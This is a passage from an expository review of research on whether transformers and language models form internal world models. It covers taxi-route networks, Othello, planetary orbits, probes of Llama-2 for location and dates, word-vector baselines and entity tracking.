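- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that wander at random, with the place where the walk stops listed as the destination.

The networks did well on the usual tests. When asked for routes between pairs of intersections that had not appeared together in training, they gave valid ones 96–99% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path in 97% of cases. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe usually identified the intersection the taxi had reached.

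### One place, two histories

Vafa and colleagues then applied their behavioural tests, which compare the continuations a network permits after different histories. For a simple example with only three states, suppose a taxi starts at A on a one-way loop.

| Intersection | Only legal turn | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | B |
| B | East | C |
| C | West | A |

The taxi is at B after "east", and again after "east, east, west, east", so a network should permit the same continuations after both routes. If it permits "east, west" after the first but not after the second, it is treating one intersection as two, which is a failure of compression.

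The history "east" ends at B, and "east, east, west" ends at A. East is the only legal turn at both, so testing only the next turn can't distinguish them. Testing the next two turns can, because only a taxi at A can go east twice. A network that permits the same continuations after both histories treats two intersections as one, which is a failure of distinction.

In the Manhattan tests, a state is the taxi's intersection together with its destination. To test compression, the researchers took two histories that led to the same state, generated 30 continuations of one, and checked how probable the network found them after the other. The pair failed if any turn in any continuation had a probability below 1%. To test distinction, they measured the share of real differences between two states that a network reproduced (recall) and the share of the differences it made that were real (precision).

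| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk network almost never treated different states as the same, but it passed only half of the compression tests. It would have passed all of them if the researchers had checked only one turn ahead.

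The scores also change when the 1% cutoff is lowered. With a cutoff of one in ten thousand, the random-walk network passed 79% of the compression tests and still scored at least 97% on both measures of distinction. With a cutoff of one in a million, it passed 99% of the compression tests but reproduced only 11% of the real differences, because a cutoff that low includes many illegal turns.

### A map drawn from a network's mistakes

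Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used a program to draw the map those routes implied. The program used real streets wherever a route allowed it. When a network made an illegal turn, the program added a false street in the direction the network gave and ended it where the rest of the route would fit best. The maps contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and many streets that would have had to pass over others.

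Occasional errors might produce such a map even if the network's own map were correct. The researchers therefore took valid routes, changed turns at random as often as the random-walk network made errors, and drew a map from the result. This map looked much more like Manhattan. The control rules out errors scattered evenly over all routes as the explanation, but not errors that cluster in particular situations. For example, if a network briefly represented the taxi's location incorrectly, it would choose a turn that is legal somewhere else, and the program would draw that turn as a street.

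### Forced detours

In a further test, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn that it rated least likely. They always left a way to reach the destination within 100 turns. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
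| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Replacing one turn in a hundred ruined a third of the routes produced by the networks trained on efficient driving. This weakness is practical as well as theoretical, since real drivers encounter closed roads.

The two original Othello networks show the same contrast. The network trained on random games passed 98% of the compression tests, while the one trained on championship games passed none. When 10% of the moves were replaced by unlikely legal ones, the random-game network finished 99% of games without an illegal move, and the championship network finished 1%. The championship network's smaller training set may explain part of the gap. But the amount of data can't fully explain the taxi networks' results, because there were ten times as many noisy shortest paths as plain ones, and they gave no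 better results on compression or detours. Variety seems to matter more, since random walks include many situations that efficient drivers avoid.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models of the time on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time. The best of the eight did so 53% of the time.

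### Finding the map inside

The probe results suggest that the random-walk network registers where the taxi is, but they don't show whether it uses that information or whether it represents the streets. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) investigated both questions in the same network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers.

They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave one direction per intersection. To decode the taxi's location, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

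To find out whether the network uses these directions, the team tried to "teleport" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just south of its destination, and should go north. From another intersection, T, just west of the destination, it should go east. The researchers subtracted the direction for X at layer 11, added the direction for T, and checked whether the network now output east. In 200 such cases, the network produced the correct move for T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and directions for random intersections worked only 8% of the time. In a larger test, the edit succeeded at least once for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections where it could be tested, and more than half the time for 94% of them.

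A network could represent every intersection without representing which ones are connected. Beckmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the network also represents the streets between them. First, they added the direction for one intersection to activations averaged over many rides, fed in a legal turn, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions then grew the most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%.

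The second test used a separate linear probe for each compass direction. Each probe predicted where a turn in its direction would lead, based on the network's activations during an ordinary ride. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections not used in their training, including for turns the taxi did not take. This information about the results of actions is closer to the stricter kind of world model used in reinforcement learning than the Othello board is.

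As a smaller network was trained, its top-five score on the first street test fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, even though the probes became more accurate. Beckmann and colleagues therefore take a high score as evidence that a network represents the streets, but don't take a low score as evidence that it doesn't.

The directions also reflect where the intersections are. A linear formula fitted to the directions for most intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.5 for a network with random weights. The team did not show that the network uses this layout.

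### A running location and a compass

The network mostly tracks the taxi's location by updating its earlier estimates instead of recomputing the location from the whole list of turns. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the locations stored at earlier positions in rides of about 30 turns, the accuracy of decoding the taxi's current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping just the last six stored locations raised it to 91.7%. Erasing the stored turns instead barely changed the accuracy.

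A correct location is enough to determine which turns are legal, but not which of them leads towards the destination. The network also has what the team calls a goal compass, a circle in the activations on which the angle gives the direction of the destination. Its median error was 18°. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of routes that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%.

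The network's routes are also inefficient because it learned from random walks, which is unrelated to its map. In one test, its routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest distance. Changing its activations along a single direction reduced this to 1.26 times, although slightly fewer routes then ended at the destination.

### Where the illegal turns come from

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to superposition, in which a network stores many features along overlapping directions. Just 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among the 4,516 directions that represent intersections. Each direction is on average 48° from its nearest neighbour, so activating one intersection's direction also partly activates others.

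Suppose the signal for the taxi's true location has a strength of 500, roughly its normal level. An intersection whose direction is 48° away then has a signal of about 335, because the cosine of 48° is 0.67. Noise would have to make up the difference of 165 for the wrong intersection to have the stronger signal. If the true signal drops to 250, the wrong one drops to about 167, and noise has to make up a difference of only 83.

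The signal does drop when a taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. This situation was rare in training, where the start and destination were usually about 9 turns apart, compared with 32 in the map-drawing test. Moments with at least 60 turns made and at least 20 to go accounted for 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the rides in this test, but 57% of the illegal turns. The errors therefore cluster, and the control with randomly changed turns could not show this.

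Detours have the same effect. No single forced turn disturbed the network's activations more than an ordinary turn. But the least likely turn usually leads away from the destination, so a series of such turns leaves the taxi far off course late in the ride.

The researchers sorted the illegal turns in the map-drawing test into four main types and tried to repair each. The last three columns show what share of the probability of illegal turns each repair removed.

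| Type of error | Share of errors | Remove the wrong intersection | Remove noise | Strengthen the true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction is strongest | 25% | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| The right intersection is strongest, but others still affect the turn | 24% | – | 90% | – |
| An almost unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 34% | 63% | 75% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active, with unusually high noise | 16% | – | 74% | – |

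They could also produce the failure on purpose. When they weakened the signal and added noise in rides where the network had the right location, it began to choose illegal turns.

### Histories that lead to the same intersection

The compression test seemed to show that the network treats one intersection as several. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories from this test. Both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

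The failures arose in the long continuations. In a test that kept the same pairs of histories and changed only the destination, 98.3% of pairs passed when the destination was up to four turns away, but only 16.7% passed when it was more than 60 turns away. Even with the distant destinations, the network still placed the taxi correctly when the histories ended.

The test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 80 turns each give a pair 2,400 chances to fail. If each turn independently had a one in 3,500 chance of falling below the cutoff, about half of all pairs would fail, so a score of 50% can come from very rare disagreements. A good score can also be misleading. Early in its training, a smaller network passed 40% of compression tests when only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal turns, because it made the same mistakes after both histories.

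As a final check, the team reran the tests while adding the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every turn.

| Test | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detours, rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The repair fixed about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns in the first test, but only about a quarter of the failed detours. The remaining failures may have different causes, or adding a fixed direction may be too crude to restore a badly corrupted location. The explanation based on weak signals and interference is therefore well supported for illegal turns but incomplete for detours.

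### Other routes and other networks

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two networks trained on efficient routes and on two smaller networks from a later paper, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). Both smaller networks were trained on the same random walks. One learned only to predict the next turn. The other also had to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next turn, and training it to do this favors summarizing the past in a compact state.

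| Network | Intersections decoded reliably | Teleportation usually works | Streets (probe) | Compass error | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 26° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, predicts activations | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 18° | 78.5% |

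The training routes made by far the biggest difference. The networks trained on efficient routes have a working sense of direction but only a poor map, which fits how they failed. They can head towards a destination along familiar streets, but a single unexpected turn may take them somewhere they represent badly. The first column probably exaggerates the gap, because a trained linear probe located the taxi in the shortest-path network with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for the averages. Even so, edits along the probe's directions worked less often than edits based on the averages.

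The small random-walk networks handled detours better than the large one, although their maps were no better overall. They lost the taxi's location in 0.56% and 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large network. Longer training may be the reason, since the small networks made six passes through the training routes while the large network made one.

The map that Teoh and colleagues drew from the network that predicts its own activations had few false streets, and most were short. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns at once also improves its compression score. Teoh and colleagues found that this method helped with detours but did not improve the compression score.

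### A good map, unreliably used

The reanalysis refutes the original argument's inference from the random-walk network's incoherent routes to an incoherent internal map. But the same evidence supports the original conclusion about the two networks trained on efficient routes, whose outputs and internal maps were both bad.

However, Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world in terms of a network's outputs, and the random-walk network still fails that definition. It would also fail a weaker one that required it to produce only valid sequences. Balogh and Jelasity cite theoretical results suggesting that training on examples can at best teach a network to do this, and not necessarily to produce every valid sequence. The random-walk network makes an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides between random pairs of intersections and in about a quarter of rides with frequent forced detours.

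Someone who gets wrong directions from a network benefits little from the correct map inside it. They could not use the repair either, because it requires knowing the taxi's true location after every turn, and anyone who can track that already has a map. The diagnosis matters more to people who build such networks. A network without a map would need a different way to learn one, but more training on long rides might be enough for a network that has the map and stops tracking the taxi's location correctly late in those rides. Beckmann and colleagues suggest this remedy but do not test it.

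### Carrying structure over to a new task

In 2025, a team that again included Vafa asked instead whether a network, when trained a little further on a new task that depends on the same world, generalises as though it had learned that world's structure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests this on planetary orbits. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

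In the simulation, as in Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The researchers then trained the network further to predict this force. After seeing 1% of the correct values for our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They repeated this with thousands of simulated solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the program was instead applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

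*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, and nothing indicated that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. A linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86) from the trained network's vectors for these symbols. Newton's law depends on distance, which a network can't compute well if it represents positions so roughly.

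Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates and added some noise so that small errors would not build up. The results depended on how many past positions a network could use. The table gives the accuracy (R²) of linear probes.

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, which are enough to determine the next one in Newton's theory, it encodes the force. The network with the long history made better predictions, so training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's account. These results come from probes alone, so they don't show that either network uses what the probes found. In this simulation, the force also depends only on the planet's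 current position, which is part of the input, so even the 0.9 may be weak evidence of what the network computed.

The Othello test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1 and gave the networks 100 labelled examples. It then scored how similarly each network treated different move sequences that lead to the same board, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 and one that hadn't learned it scored 0.71, so learning the game gave no advantage on this measure.

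Other results from the same study are more favourable. When the new task was to decide which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. It also did better on two other tasks about where the discs were. Random labels have no relation to the colours of individual squares, so a representation that stores the board square by square helps little with them. The activations also encode other information, such as which squares were played recently, and with 100 examples a network may use any of it. The random labels test which information a network uses on an arbitrary new task, and a network can do badly on them even if it represents the board accurately.

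### States that permit the same moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also suggests that the networks may generalise by treating boards that allow the same moves as alike. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish two such Othello boards, at least until their legal moves differ later in the game. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards often had some wrong squares but still implied the right legal moves. On the tasks with random labels, the networks were also more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards allowed the same moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for other pairs.

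Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, and 91% of the intersection directions were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. This grouping limits the damage from interference. If the network briefly confuses an intersection with one that has a similar direction, the next turn is often still legal because the two often allow the same turns. The network can then correct the mistake using the locations stored at earlier positions.

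Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through 300,000 training steps and found that grouping did not prevent it from telling intersections apart. After 3,000 steps, its directions gave exactly the right legal turns for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be decoded reliably. By the end of training, 99.6% could be, and most directions were still closest to their own group. This network learned which turns each intersection allows before it learned to tell the intersections apart, so a tendency to group states by their legal moves is weak evidence against a map.

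## Do language models hold a map of places and dates, or word associations?

The taxi network learned the layout of Manhattan from lists of turns, but language models learn from text, where a city's name often appears near the names of its neighbours, its language and its local food. If a probe can read a city's location from a model's activations, the model might contain a map, or the probe might be relying on those associations.

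### Latitude and longitude from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates, ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict the location or date by ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

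‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

A contains the activations for all the names, and Y contains the true values. The first term measures the error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The table gives R² on names held back from training. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Names | Number | 7B model | 70B model |
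|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes much less accurate.

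Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. The model might store only which country a place is in, with one direction per country. A probe could then give the direction for France a weight of 46 degrees north and the one for Brazil a weight of 10 degrees south. It would put every French town in the middle of France, using coordinates it learned in its own training rather than any stored in the model.

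Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes on data that left out one whole country, state or New York borough, then tested them on the places in it. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the group raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries, from 0.12 to 0.19 for states and from 0.26 to 0.43 for boroughs. The error hardly changed when they left out a century of historical figures. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into ours. They concede that a hierarchy of groups, such as regions that span several countries, could produce the same result.

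Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that follow location or date. This is stronger evidence in one respect, because the model's own training set these neurons' weights without coordinates. When they held one time neuron at different values, Llama-2-7B changed the decade it gave for a famous song, film or book after the words "was written in 19". Setting a space neuron to zero did the most damage to predictions such as "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in". They conclude that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and conjecture that these ingredients belong to a fuller causal model that the network uses for inference.

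### What neighbouring words give away

Researchers had recovered rough maps from word counts long before Llama-2. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They measured how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities were in three newspapers, then had a program place cities with similar contexts close together on a plane. The arrangement correlated with the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth in a similar way.

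Such an arrangement cannot distinguish north from south, because turning a map upside down leaves all the distances unchanged. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, solved this by comparing static word embeddings for 25 European capitals with those for the compass directions:

latitude score = cos(city, "North") − cos(city, "South")

Across eight languages, real latitude explained 24% of the variation in these scores, and real longitude explained 10% of the variation in the equivalent east-west scores. The researchers also asked Italians which of two Italian cities was further north. Accuracy depended more on the real difference in latitude, but response times depended more on the difference in the word-based scores, so people may use word associations too.

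These maps are crude, but a theory explains why word statistics might support much better ones. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that how often two places or times appear together, allowing for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between them. They prove that word embeddings then represent position as a set of waves, with slow waves strongest. For evenly spaced points on a ring, with positions *x* between −1 and 1, the waves are sin π*x*, cos π*x*, sin 2π*x* and so on. A linear probe can combine them to recover *x*:

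*x* = (2/π)(sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − … )

At *x* = 0.5, the first term gives 0.64, the first three give 0.42 and the first five give 0.55, so the estimate gradually approaches 0.5. Karkada and colleagues found similar slow waves across the 48 contiguous US states, both in word embeddings and in a large language model, even though real places are not evenly spaced.

The pattern depends on more than names appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, and the circle of months described earlier still appeared in the word embeddings. Many other words are still associated with particular seasons, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". They argue that geography works the same way. This may not hold for every method, since *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020) reports that traditional word-vector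 models recover maps only if the place names occur together. Still, one would expect orderly coordinates inside a language model whether it held word associations or a map.

### The same probes without a language model

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had found only "limited geographic information" in the language models of the time, although larger models did best. Gurnee and Tegmark considered that work limited because it tested small models on a few hundred cities. Their own dataset was much larger, but they did not test static word embeddings on it.

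Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this test on the world places and historical figures, with the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test names. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its words' static vectors, without running it through a network, so "Lake Victoria" was halfway between the vectors for "lake" and "Victoria". R² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors.

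Some of the associations behind these scores are easy to recognise. The vectors for places further east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising". Places further west tend to be closer to the names of American universities such as "Purdue", and southern places are closer to "dengue".

An average of word vectors cannot distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The next table compares these entity vectors with word averages and two language models, using only names that have an entity vector. For places, the two R² values are for latitude and longitude.

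| Source of the vectors | R², places | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
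| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors predict year of death better than Pythia, an older and smaller language model, and their R² is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. On places, they match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, so Pythia presumably places most names more accurately but gets some badly wrong. Llama-2 is clearly the most accurate on places by both measures.

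Entity vectors are a fixed record of associations, yet they support accurate decoding without any processing of the name. Successful decoding from a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model has built something beyond associations. This does not mean that geography is absent, since the entity vectors themselves contain a good deal of it.

### Where a map should do better

A predictor can reach a high R² for world coordinates with very little information about where places are within their countries. Barenholtz tested one that was given each place's true country and always answered with that country's average position, so it would put Lille and Marseille at the same point. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's scores. Similarly, a predictor given only the century of a person's death scored 1.00 after rounding.

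A map should also show where cities are within a country, such as Lille being north of Marseille. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true positions and measured the correlation between what remained. The correlations for latitude and longitude were 0.36 and 0.24 for Llama-2, 0.25 and 0.11 for the entity vectors, and 0.07 and 0.05 for GloVe. For year of death within centuries, no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

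These low figures partly reflect how the probes were trained. A probe that minimises error over the whole world reduces its error far more by distinguishing Brazil from Japan than Lille from Marseille. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear formula could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains more detailed geography than the standard probe picks up, and these word vectors account for only part of it. Richer associations, such as those in the entity vectors, might account for more.

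A further test leaves out a whole continent. If the model had a single coordinate system that a weighted sum could read, a probe trained on the other continents should also work on the missing one, but none of the probes did. Llama-2's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average, and the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because it left out countries, whose neighbours usually remained in the training data.

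This failure is evidence against a flat map with a uniform scale, but weaker evidence against a map of any other shape. Karkada and colleagues describe the maps in these representations as curved sheets, and a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet can predict badly on another. The static vectors failed too, so the result does not favour either explanation of Llama-2's accuracy.

The language models had a small advantage over static vectors on dates. Barenholtz divided people into five equal-sized groups in order of death year and left out one group at a time. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below zero.

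The same control, averaged word vectors, weakens some claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported directions in 25 language models that separate sentences about pain from similar sentences about other things. When Barenholtz used word vectors instead, a random pain sentence scored higher than a random comparison sentence 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for the language models. Barenholtz also used word vectors to identify a character's emotion in stories that didn't name it. They gave the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. That test followed a method used on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with different stories, because the originals were not public. In both original studies, the researchers also changed their models' behaviour by intervening, and the word-vector comparison does not test those results.

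### Reading a location from the spelling

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg set an even simpler baseline for the same probes. It uses only how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in a name. Spelling can be informative because names come from particular languages and some include their own location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County" in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. The last two columns show how much of the gap between this baseline's score and a perfect score the published probes closed. As in Garg's other tests of language models, these percentages are approximate.

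| Names | Floor from spelling | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Across the world or the United States, a probe can recover from the language model most of the variation in location that spelling doesn't explain. For New York, the smaller model's R² of 0.22 is below the floor, and the larger model's 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error, 0.29 to 0.37. The probe may be using only the boroughs and numbers that often appear in the city's place names. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on New York, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual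 cities. Neither these scores nor the poor results on missing boroughs provide evidence of such a map in Llama-2. A better model might just make better use of the clues in the names.

Barenholtz's averaged word vectors scored 0.50–0.59 on world places, no better than the spelling floor of 0.61. The comparison is not exact, because Garg also allowed nonlinear methods and the two studies scored slightly different sets of names. Even so, the averaged vectors may succeed largely because of what the names contain, such as "Iowa" or a Spanish word for "saint". The entity vectors, at 0.79, are much better evidence that associations between a place and its surroundings contain information about its location.

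This distinction matters for whether a world model is *learned* in the sense defined earlier. The letters in a name are part of the raw input, but an entity vector is not, because it also contains what another program learned from Wikipedia. Llama-2's world coordinates seem to pass this test against the spelling baseline, while the New York coordinates do not.

### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

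None of these comparisons shows whether a language model uses the location a probe reads. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested this on GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They changed its activations for city names until a probe read a different location, then checked which country a separate classifier predicted from the last layer. Moving the probe's reading closer to a city's true location improved the classifier's accuracy, moving it further away reduced the accuracy, and random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for South American countries and fell for Asian ones, but not by enough to change its answer.

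Chen and colleagues also had the model complete a sentence giving a city's name and "is located in the country of". Improving the decoded location raised the model's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while making it worse lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could not help much. Another possibility is that 80 rounds of pushing the activations away from their normal values damaged more than the location.

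These experiments are evidence that GPT-Neo uses something related to location. But the task was always to name a country, so they can't distinguish between moving a city on an internal map and making it seem more Argentine. The evidence from the space neuron that affects the word "Europe" has the same limitation.

### A test that could separate the two readings

Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world, and accepts that the comparison cannot fully determine whether Llama-2's advantage comes from richer associations or a different kind of structure. The entity vectors had an unfair advantage because each place or person was already identified, while Llama-2 had to work that out from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Averaged word vectors, however, ignore word order and probably understate how much information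 associations can capture. The largest language model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so more recent ones might contain better maps.

Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what their names and associations suggest. An invented town would work well. Consider these two descriptions:

- "Velmar lies north of Lyon. Velmar"
- "Lyon lies north of Velmar. Velmar"

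Suppose two descriptions of an invented town, Velmar, use the same words, but the first places it north of Lyon and the second places it south. Their averaged word vectors are identical. If each description is followed by a second mention of Velmar, the model can use the whole description when it processes the name there. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary French towns and apply it at that second mention. If the model places Velmar on a map, its decoded latitude should be higher than Lyon's in the first case and lower in the second. Knowing only that Velmar is probably in France would not produce this difference.

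The model might still work out the new latitude without using it, so the test also needs an intervention within one country. For example, researchers could move the decoded position of a real French town from near Lille to near Marseille and ask the model which city is closer. As with the edited Othello boards, they can work out the correct answer from the new position before they run the model. They should also ask about distances and directions to places that rarely appear in text with either city, because the model could answer the first question correctly even if the edit only strengthened the town's association with Marseille.

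## Do language models keep track of the situation a text describes?

A famous city keeps much the same associations from one text to the next, which is why fixed word vectors can roughly place it on a map. Fixed associations are much less use when a situation changes within the text, as in this story:

"The coin is in the red box and the key is in the blue box. Ann moves the coin to the green box. Then she moves the key to the red box."

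| | Red box | Blue box | Green box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Coin | Key | – |
| Ann moves the coin | – | Key | Coin |
| Ann moves the key | Key | – | Coin |

If we swap "coin" and "key" throughout, the story contains exactly the same words, but the coin ends up in the red box. No fixed vector for either word can give the right answer for both versions. A reader also has to infer that the blue box ends up empty.

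A language model could handle such stories by keeping a record of what each box contains and updating it after each sentence. It could instead keep no record and gather the relevant sentences only when it has to predict the word after "The red box contains the".

### Reading the situation from activations

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested whether two language models, BART and T5, keep track of the situation a text describes in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They gave the models texts about pouring liquids between beakers and about exploring a text adventure game. Linear probes on the models' activations could read the current state of the things described, and editing the activations predictably changed the text the models generated.

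Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later found that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026). In a story about boxes, for example, a probe can be right about every untouched box without tracking any changes.

A probe might also compute the changes itself. Jin and Rinard (2024) designed a test for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer on programs for moving around a grid. The training data showed the grid before and after each program ran, but not in between. As training progressed, probes became better at reading the intermediate states from the network's activations.

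Jin and Rinard then changed what the commands meant and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the same activations. If "move" and "turn left" traded meanings, for example, a probe that merely collects the commands and works out their effects should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. But if the network has already computed the states under the original meanings, those states should be easier to predict. The probes did predict the original states more accurately, which is good evidence that the network did some of the computation.

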